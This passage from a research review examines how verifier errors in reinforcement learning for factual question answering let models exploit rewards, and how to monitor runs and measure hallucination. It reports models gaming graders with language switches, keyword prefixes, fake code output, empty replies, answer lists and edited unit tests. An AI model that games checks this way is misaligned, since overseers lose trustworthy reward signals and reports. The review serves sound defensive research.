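False negatives mostly delayed learning, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct replies, OLMo had not caught up by the end of the run. The models could also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every correct reply in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then got better at the sums. In factual training with a three-way reward, abstaining may be an easier way to avoid such rejections. That would fit the result from Wei and colleagues, whose model abstained on nearly every question when they used a rule-based verifier.

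Accepting near misses did much more harm than accepting half of all wrong replies at random. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every reply earned the same reward and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

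With the "Certainly" error, the models began their replies with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Accuracy stopped improving because right and wrong replies earned the same reward. Qwen could still find the right answers, though not reliably. Given 16 attempts, it solved 90.0% of questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after training without verifier errors. With the "python" error, the models wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

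These patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but how much harm each verifier error did depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so that error did no harm. But accepting near misses made this model's accuracy collapse at most tolerances, instead of just stalling.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

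To explain why the two keywords had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a feature t as

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \cdots + A^*_n}{n}$$

where n is the number of replies with the feature and A*₁ to A*ₙ are the advantages that a perfect verifier would give them. A positive value means that replies with the feature are right more often than other replies to the same questions. Take the eight replies about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, where the two right ones had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. A feature found in one right and one wrong reply would have a conditional advantage of about +0.58. A feature found only in wrong replies would have −0.58.

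The researchers then chose 51 three-token phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo model's replies. For each phrase, they trained the model with a verifier that accepted any reply containing it.

| Phrase | Share of replies before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
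| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common. With "reason step by", for example, the model kept repeating its instructions and never answered. Less common phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear during training and did little harm.

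The researchers say that such phrases disappear because correct answers don't reinforce them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the faulty verifier accepts every reply that contains such a phrase and so never gives that reply a negative advantage. Probably, most groups of sampled replies don't contain the phrase, and training on those groups reinforces correct answers written without it.

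The verifier must also make an error often enough for a model to learn to exploit it. When the verifier accepted wrong replies containing "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training was close to normal.

A developer can estimate conditional advantage before training by hand-labeling a sample of replies, but only for features they already suspect. The experiments also covered only one arithmetic task, with errors the researchers designed.

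### Using a perfect verifier for some steps

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier would help. Using it once every 10 steps turned most plateaus into delays, but only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Using it every second step prevented that collapse.

In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. A developer who can run frequent perfect checks may do better to use them for every update and train for fewer steps.

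### A grader that failed during training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found exploitable errors in real verifiers. The researchers first tested three rule-based checkers on mathematics, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. About 99% or more of the replies the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 78–95% of the correct replies, depending on the checker and question set. On general science questions, they accepted only 35–58% of the correct replies.

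Adding a small language model to review the answers that the rule-based verifier rejected raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. It also increased training time by 25.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to be a better grader. On replies that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the replies it accepted were right, up from 68%. But about 450 steps into training with this grader, the reward surged while GPT-4o's scores for the trained model's replies fell. The model had learned to give replies with no real content, which the grader accepted. The rules did not prevent this, because the hybrid sent everything they rejected to the grader.

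This happened on all three training sets. The table shows each run's best benchmark score.

| Training questions | Rules only | Hybrid with the fine-tuned grader | Approximate step when the reward diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 200 |

The science questions are the closest to factual training. The model scored 36.4 on them before training, and even the best version trained with the exploited grader scored slightly lower.

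Huang and colleagues also gave various graders 13 kinds of empty or misleading reply. One grader accepted 77.9% of the replies of one kind. Larger graders were usually harder to fool. xVerify, which returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was the most resistant. When it was used as the grader in a training run, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

The untrained version of the exploited grader also accepted many empty replies in this test, but the model did not exploit that version in training. A developer therefore can't tell from a grader's weaknesses alone which ones the model will exploit.

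### Which error the model finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a reply pattern's exposure to predict whether the model will learn to exploit it. Exposure is how often the model produces the pattern multiplied by how often the verifier wrongly accepts it. For example, with 256 replies per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of replies and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.1% of replies is rewarded only about 0.24 times per step, even if it passes 95% of the time.

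On its own, their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 patterns the researchers studied in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so they fine-tuned it to produce them more often. It then exploited the grader in 12 of 33 training runs on mathematics. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of them. Three further runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

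These three runs are reassuring about short training of a small model, but a longer run gives the model more time to find a verifier error. The time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern too rare to matter in 300 steps might matter in 3,000.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. At the start of training, graders accepted about a fifth of replies to these, compared with almost two-thirds of replies to easy ones, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem. Questions about rare facts are hard in the same sense, so factual training may be most at risk on the questions where hallucination is most common, though nobody has tested this directly.

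When Lyu and colleagues made the verifier reject the first pattern a model had exploited, the model started exploiting another one, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

### What models could exploit in factual training

The best evidence from factual questions concerns replies that name several candidate answers. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They first rewarded it for the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its reply. The model made its answers much longer by adding irrelevant information. When the researchers penalized length, it listed possible answers within the limit.

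Using a language model as the verifier solved both problems and raised the final score by 34.71 points over the first reward and 19.48 over the second. The same verifier seems to have provided both the reward and the final score, which favors this method, so the true gains may be smaller.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a model trained with a reward described as exact match learned to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. A strict exact match would reject such answers, so the check was probably looser than that. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which combines the share of the reference's words found in the reply with the share of the reply's words found in the reference.

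F1 discourages long answers but still rewards short lists. Suppose a model thinks Paris and London are equally likely to be the correct answer. Naming one city scores 0.5 on average, while naming both scores about 0.67 every time. It is safer to require a single final answer and reject lists, as the *SimpleQA Verified* grading instructions do.

In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the SimpleQA grading instructions in training. They warn that weaker model graders may accept excessively long replies that are wrong.

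The closest evidence on vague answers comes from longer texts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one reward for accuracy and detail led the model to add general statements that were true but less relevant. Its replies won 36.9% of comparisons with those of the original model. Combining the accuracy reward with one for relevance raised this to 54.4%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of long replies, and the reward it examined rose with the number of such claims.

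A model giving short answers might do something similar by replying "in the 1950s" when the question asks for a year, though these studies did not test short answers. The reply may be true, so it would not necessarily increase falsehoods, but if the verifier accepted it, the model would learn to avoid specific answers.

The claim that a model can exploit leniency about near dates is also an inference, drawn from the decimal sums. Suppose a model has narrowed an event down to five consecutive, equally likely years, and the verifier accepts answers that are off by one. If the model names the middle year, it passes 60% of the time but is exactly right only 20% of the time. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected answers score −1, naming that year scores +0.2 on average, compared with −0.6 under an exact check. The tolerance therefore trains the model to state a year that is wrong 80% of the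 time.

A model needs some knowledge of an event to give a date close to the right one, but not to include a keyword, so the false-positive rate would probably not reach the 100% it reached with the sums. The risk of false positives is nevertheless another reason to match years and dates exactly.

### Monitoring a training run

A developer can look for exploitable errors before training by giving the verifier empty, vague and multiple-answer replies to real questions. Sampling replies from the starting model then shows how often it produces each kind. If the model often produces a kind of reply that the verifier often wrongly accepts, that error needs fixing first. This test can't reveal errors on kinds of replies that nobody thought to try.

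The most useful safeguard during training is a trusted check that is not used in the reward. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled replies to 1,000 training questions and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. If the two disagree on 5% of replies, the gap between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a three-point increase in the gap between one checkpoint and the next is unlikely to be due to chance. At the grading prices that Feng and colleagues reported, 1,000 verdicts would cost roughly $1 to $3.

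The trusted check has to cover more than the training verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a strong verifier and a list of criteria did better on those criteria but worse when similarly strong graders judged its replies as a whole. For factual training, the trusted check should also test whether a reply gives one specific answer to the question.

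A model used as the trusted check can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training produced replies that fooled both the training grader and the separate grader used to assess the results. People therefore also need to label new replies during training, since the first hand audit covers only the starting model's replies. They need to sample from the accepted replies, where exploits are found, and take extra samples from questions the starting model rarely answered correctly. If 100 randomly chosen accepted replies are all correct, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3% of accepted replies are wrong.

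A developer can track coverage and reply length at every step because they require no labels beyond the verifier's records. The table lists warning signs and their likely causes.

| Change during training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls | The model is exploiting the verifier |
| The verifier accepts nearly every reply, but the trusted score is much lower | An exploited error has stopped learning |
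| Coverage falls toward zero | False negatives or the abstention trap |
| Coverage rises while accuracy on attempted questions falls | The reward favors guessing, or an exploit works on any question |
| Replies become much longer | Padding or lists of candidates |
| Replies become much shorter | Replies without content, or more abstentions |

A sudden change in reply length, in either direction, is a reason to read a sample of replies. Some of the collapsing runs in the decimal-sum experiments produced very long replies, while in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues replies became shorter as the model came to rely on an exploit. Length alone doesn't prove there is a problem, since replies can also become shorter because the model has learned to answer directly.

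Developers should choose stopping rules before the run, since a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. No study has tested such rules on factual training, but these are reasonable starting points:

- Stop if the share of replies that are wrong but accepted rises at least five points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. Lyu and colleagues used this threshold to date exploitation of individual patterns, testing 200 replies every 10 steps.
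- Stop if the training reward rises over several checkpoints while the trusted score falls.
- Pause if coverage drops below the lowest level that would be acceptable in the finished model. A model caught in the abstention trap may not recover.

After stopping training, the developer should correct the verifier, repeat the audit and resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. Continuing from the latest checkpoint is riskier, because the models in the decimal-sum experiments usually kept the rewarded feature even when some of the updates used a perfect verifier.

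## Measuring whether hallucinations fell

A trained model can give fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of them. Studies also define "hallucination rate" in different ways, so the same change can look large or small depending on the definition.

### One change, several figures

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions. Before training, it gets 400 right, gets 500 wrong, and declines to answer 100. After training, it gets 390 right, gets 200 wrong, and declines to answer 410.

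| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 50% | 20% |
| Right answers as a share of attempts | 44% | 66% |
| Attempts as a share of all questions (coverage) | 90% | 59% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 33% |
| Right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions | −10 | +19 |

Accuracy over all questions barely changed, from 40% to 39%.

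Wei and colleagues and *KARL* calculate the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, which introduced RLEC, reports accuracy among attempts, and *Wrong with Confidence* reports the share of attempts that are wrong, which would be 56% and 34% here. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 economically important topics. Its current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, divides wrong answers by all questions that the model did not answer correctly. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as does the truthfulness score of Wei and colleagues.

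A model that declines every question has no wrong answers, so the share of all questions answered wrongly means little unless coverage is also reported. Accuracy among attempts can reach 100% if the model answers ten easy questions and declines the rest. Less obviously, the AA-Omniscience rate can rise when a model improves. If the trained model above correctly answered 100 of the questions it had declined and made no new errors, its rate would rise from 33% to 39%, because the same 200 wrong answers would be divided by 510 questions instead of 610.

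Combined scores can mislead too. *KARL* ranks methods by a reliability score, (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T, where T, U and F are the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. When a model answers fewer than half the questions, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises this score. For example, a model that gets 10% right and declines the rest scores 0.19, but it would score 0.35 if it also gave wrong answers to another 40%. This affects the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, where *KARL* scored 51.3 and the three-way reward 26.0, even though right answers minus wrong ones came to 2.1 for *KARL* and 6.8 for the three-way reward.

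The share of all questions answered wrongly can also fall while the error rate among attempted questions rises. *Wrong with Confidence* asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, first in full and then with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the name Geronimo. When the detail was missing, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Among the questions they attempted, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

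A comparison with random refusals shows whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong. If the untrained model in the example had cut its attempts from 900 to 590 by declining at random, it would have given about 262 right answers and 328 wrong ones. The trained model gave 390 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong.

### Designing the test

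The test questions must ask about facts that were not in the training set, which is why the section on answer keys recommended splitting the data by fact. Public test questions can also leak into later training data. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on its public and private questions. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign that publication has inflated them.

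With 1,000 questions, a fall in wrong answers from 50% to 20% has a margin of error of about four points, so it is clearly real. The margin for right answers is about the same, so if they fall from 40% to 39%, training could have lowered accuracy by several points or not at all. Testers can narrow this margin by recording the outcome of each question before and after training. If the model lost 60 right answers and gained 50, the margin for the one-point loss shrinks to about two points. The tester also learns that training changed whether the model got 110 questions right, which the totals don't show.

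The model needs the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, because adding a line that lets it abstain can change coverage greatly even without training. Results also depend on when in training the model is tested. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-0530. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while accuracy rose only slightly. Most of the rise in accuracy came later, so an early test would have shown mainly that refusals had replaced wrong answers.

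The grader should differ from the training verifier, since a model that has learned to exploit the verifier will also exploit it in the test. *KARL* used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as both verifier and grader, so its results may reflect such exploitation. Wei and colleagues repeated their test on CRAG, with documents, using three graders.

| Grader | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
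| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 45.3% | 20.2% |
| Gemma3-27B-Instruct | 42.9% | 18.2% |

The reduction was 24 or 25 points with every grader, so it does not depend on the choice of grader. The two tests also need to use the same grader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several benchmarks in August, including AA-Omniscience, scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust.

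People should check a sample of the verdicts, because model graders can all make the same mistake, though human raters can too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the two raters rarely disagreed, yet both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later audit changed 247 of the 1,420 factual labels to abstentions. In a test of a trained model, the same mistake would hide much of the improvement, because the more cautious model would ask for clarification more often.

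The people who check replies should also note whether the model hedged, since none of the measures in the table records this. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the presence or absence of a hedge was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Even so, the result suggests that users will often be unable to tell from the wording which replies are still wrong after training.

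Finally, the test should include other subjects, longer answers and tasks that don't require recalling facts, because the training can harm performance on them. After Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG with R-Tuning, the relabeling method described earlier, it gave wrong answers to only 6.4% of the GSM8K word problems, the lowest rate of any method they compared. But it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training.

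### How far the gains carry over

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, so their other three question sets test whether the new behavior transfers. The table gives results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answering from memory, before and after training with the three-way reward. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Test set | Wrong | Right | Accuracy among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
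| CRAG | 44.5% → 16.3% | 40.1% → 38.7% | 47% → 70% |
| Natural Questions | 49.2% → 30.9% | 43.9% → 43.8% | 47% → 59% |
| HotpotQA | 53.9% → 18.9% | 34.0% → 33.2% | 39% → 64% |
| MuSiQue | 64.7% → 16.0% | 10.5% → 8.2% | 14% → 34% |
| Average | 53.1% → 20.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% | 38% → 60% |

On average, wrong answers fell by 32.6 percentage points and abstentions rose by 33.7, so nearly all of the reduction came from abstaining. The model abstained disproportionately on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. If it had abstained on the same share of questions at random, it would have answered about 19% of all questions correctly and 32% wrongly, instead of 31% and 20.5%.

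The model also improved on the three question sets it had not trained on, but by different amounts. The reward favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, but on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, only 34% of attempted answers were right. So the model still attempted many questions it should have declined.

Refusals do not explain every drop in wrong answers. Some CRAG questions name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" On these, training cut wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5% and raised right answers from 49.5% to 68.9%, while refusals rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 103 questions, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

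Training on factual questions with the three-way reward did not damage the model's arithmetic. On GSM8K, the trained model solved 84.6% of problems, compared with 83.0% before training, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

*KARL* trained models on Natural Questions and tested them on a more distant subject, the biomedical questions in BioASQ. The table compares *KARL* with the three-way reward.

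| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama, *KARL* | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 43.2% | 35.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 25.2% | 7.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen, *KARL* | 43.0% | 21.8% | 35.2% |

Both rewards greatly reduced wrong answers in a subject the models had not trained on. But the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy here by 16.8 points, while Wei and colleagues found an average loss of about one point with the same starting model. The three-way reward also lowered Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 64.3% to 53.4%, compared with 62.5% for *KARL*. The two teams used different training questions and settings, so it is unclear why their results differ. A developer can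 expect a model trained this way to stay cautious in new subjects, but has to measure how many right answers it loses.

The RLEC results on *SimpleQA Verified* are much less encouraging. A model with 4 billion parameters fell on average 38 percentage points short of the accuracy requested in the prompt. A model with 30 billion parameters did little better, with an average shortfall of 36.8 points, almost the same as the 37.2 points after training with a binary reward. When the researchers pooled the questions from all eight benchmarks, the shortfall was only 0.1 points, because the larger and easier sets dominated the total. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would miss the failure on rare facts.

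Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the original SimpleQA. Their training cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 70.6% of questions to 13.0%, while right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. This is one of the largest reductions in the share of all questions answered wrongly in any of these studies, yet only about 12% of the answers the trained model gave were right. The reward helps explain this low accuracy. It was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right.

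These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues. Training can remove most wrong answers about obscure facts and still leave the remaining answers unreliable. The model knows so few of these facts that its wrong answers outnumber its right ones even if it answers only a small share of the questions it should decline.

### From short answers to long ones

Testing whether training on short answers helps with long ones would require training a model only on short answers, then checking the individual claims in its longer replies. Wang and colleagues came close, but they trained on short and long answers together. A model grader split each long reply into claims, and the reply received the main reward only if every claim was supported. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 100 questions from each of two tests. The numbers of true and false claims are calculated from the published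 averages.

| Test | Share of claims supported | True claims per reply | False claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (varied topics) | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, the model made far fewer false claims and slightly more true ones. On LongFact, it made about six fewer true claims and two fewer false ones per reply. MiMo improved much less on biographies, where the share of its claims that were supported rose from 19.1% to 27.2%.

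The share of biographies with no false claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this measure counts a refusal as a fully correct reply. People who read the replies found that the trained model refused to answer about 30% of the questions, which would account for most of the rise.

Wang and colleagues believe that the model learned this caution from short questions. That is plausible, but training on long answers could also have taught it, since a reply that makes no claims contains no unsupported ones. Separating the two effects would require a third model trained only on the short questions. The *KARL* researchers consider their reward less suited to long answers, because it classes every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, and a long reply is often partly right.

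### Where leading models stand

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often the leading models make factual errors. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The version released in October 2026 has 3,000 questions and omits questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

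The table follows one series of Anthropic models. The first two rows come from the original version. The shares of wrong answers and the hallucination rate in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 43 |
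| Claude Fable 5.2 (new version) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and main score on the current leaderboard. It still answers about one question in eight wrongly, and when it does not know an answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows how much the choice of measure matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the newer model attempted more questions and that its hallucination rate rose by nine points. But right and wrong answers rose by the same amount, less than two per 100 questions, so the main score did not change. Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than its predecessor even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

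Google's models have changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4%, the lowest of any model. Changes to the questions since then are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the three highest main scores, so Gemini 4 Carbon can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. It is therefore much more cautious than Fable 5.2 but less accurate.

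A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, ranks third at 8%. On the original version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, as the lowest at 1%.

Leaderboards that penalize wrong answers could weaken the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. But because of how the hallucination rate is defined, the best models can lose points by answering correctly instead of abstaining. If Fable 5.2 did this on one more question in every 100, its combined score on the two measures would fall slightly, from about 10.04 to 10.00 out of 15.

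### What the laboratories disclose

Several AI companies have published research on this kind of training. Meta employees co-wrote the study by Wei and colleagues, RLEC came from ByteDance's Seed team, and Xiaomi employees worked with Peking University on the study by Wang and colleagues. These papers give the reward rules and test results in detail, but the experiments used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how the companies train their main products.

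Benchmark results cannot show which change to a model lowered its hallucination rate. Google could have lowered Gemini's rate by rewarding abstentions during reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning on examples of refusals or by changing the instructions the model receives, and any of these could have produced the same score. The fall from 88% to 4% shows that a developer can make a leading model decline to answer far more often, but it is not evidence that training on checks against reference answers was the cause.

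## How the loop compares with other rewards based on a check

The loop works only for questions that have reference answers. Other training schemes base their reward on a different check, and several work without reference answers.

| Source of the reward | What the verifier compares the reply with | Usual error | Can the model exploit it? | Suitable questions | Effect on hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
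| Reference answer (the loop) | A recorded answer | Rules reject right answers; model graders often accept wrong ones | Sometimes, especially with model graders | Short factual questions | Large reduction if abstaining earns more than a wrong answer; possible increase if not |
| Unit tests | Expected outputs of a program | Accept faulty programs | Yes, especially if it can edit the tests | Programming | No check on facts |
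| Formal proof | A formal statement of the problem | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement | Only through faulty statements | Mathematics | No check on most facts |
| Retrieved documents | Passages about the topic | Depends on how the verifier treats claims the passages don't mention | Yes, with short, vague or irrelevant replies | Factual questions of any length | Large reduction in the best results |
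| Learned preference model | Predicted human preferences | Overlooks factual errors | Yes | Almost any | Little change, or an increase |
| Rubric | A list of criteria | Credits criteria the reply does not meet | Yes | Open-ended tasks | Unclear |
| Majority vote or confidence | The model's own answers or probabilities | Accepts falsehoods the model often repeats | Yes | Questions without recorded answers | Reduction in one early study; risk of entrenching errors |
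| Probability of the reference answer | The wording of a recorded answer | Gives too little credit to other wordings | Less easily, with no separate grader to fool | Short answers after reasoning | No incentive to abstain |

### Unit tests and formal proofs

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In the simplest reward, a program earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The tests accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written, but they miss errors on inputs that nobody tested. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

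Extra tests can cause the opposite error, rejecting correct code. Of the tests a language model wrote to close such gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct repair. A model that can edit the testing program can also do that instead of solving the problem. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini learned to edit the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

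Neither check can establish where Yo-Yo Ma was born, because no calculation reveals it. Someone has to record the answer or find a document that contains it. Rewarding only correct solutions also makes models less willing to say "I don't know", as Shi and colleagues found with mathematics problems.

### Checking claims against documents

Checking replies against documents is the closest alternative to checking them against reference answers. A verifier finds relevant passages and compares them with the reply, so nobody has to write the answer in advance. It can check a biography or an explanation as well as a single date.

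Tian and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and called it factuality tuning. They sampled biographies and medical answers from small Llama models. GPT-3.5 split each text into separate claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. A text's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. DPO then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair. Tian and colleagues report that this reduced false claims by around 50% or more in biographies and by over 25% in medical answers.

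The table shows the average number of true and false claims per text for versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Version | Biographies: true / false | Medical answers: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Factuality tuning with Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| Factuality tuning with a model's confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 5.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on human preferences | 21.4 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 6.7 |
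| Llama-2-Chat after factuality tuning with Wikipedia | 20.0 / 4.4 | 11.9 / 6.2 |

The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started from the finished chatbot. False claims fell by 30% in biographies and 7% in medical answers.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed pairs with online reinforcement learning and rewarded each claim separately. In its method, RLFH, the model being trained is also the verifier. It splits its reply into claims, compares them with Wikipedia and labels each one correct, wrong or unverifiable, with separate labels for hedged claims. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.

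The training program attaches a reward to the end of each claim, so a true claim is rewarded even if the next one is false. The reward is positive for a true claim and negative for a false or unverifiable one, and its size depends on how informative the claim is. A further reward for informative sentences discourages refusals and very short replies.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions. The share of its claims that were true rose from 65.2% to 71.4% on separate HotpotQA questions and from 48.7% to 55.8% on biographies, which were not part of the training. But the share of biography requests it answered fell from 84% to 79%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of biography requests answered fell from 73% to 59%.

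On average, using the model as its own verifier worked at least as well as using a fixed one. But the researchers warn that a model could repeat an error and then approve it. Access to Wikipedia reduces this risk only if the model reads the passages correctly.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, used documents to check the reasoning before the answer. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 2. Any other answer earns

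$$-1 + \min\left(\frac{n}{15},\,1\right)$$

where n is the number of claims in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports. A wrong answer therefore earns −0.6 if the reasoning contains six supported claims, and 0 if it contains 15 or more. False claims don't lower the reward, so the model can earn more by adding true statements that don't help answer the question. It earns nothing extra for replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know".

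After training with checks on the reasoning, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 1.92% to 4.56% for one 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 5.19% to 4.58% for another. Ordinary SFT reached 4.12% on the first and 4.90% on the second, so checking the reasoning added little or nothing on this test. In every case, about 95% or more of the attempted answers were still wrong.

### One verdict for the whole reply

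*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the document check to a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 0 if the retrieved passages contradict anything in the reply and 1 otherwise.

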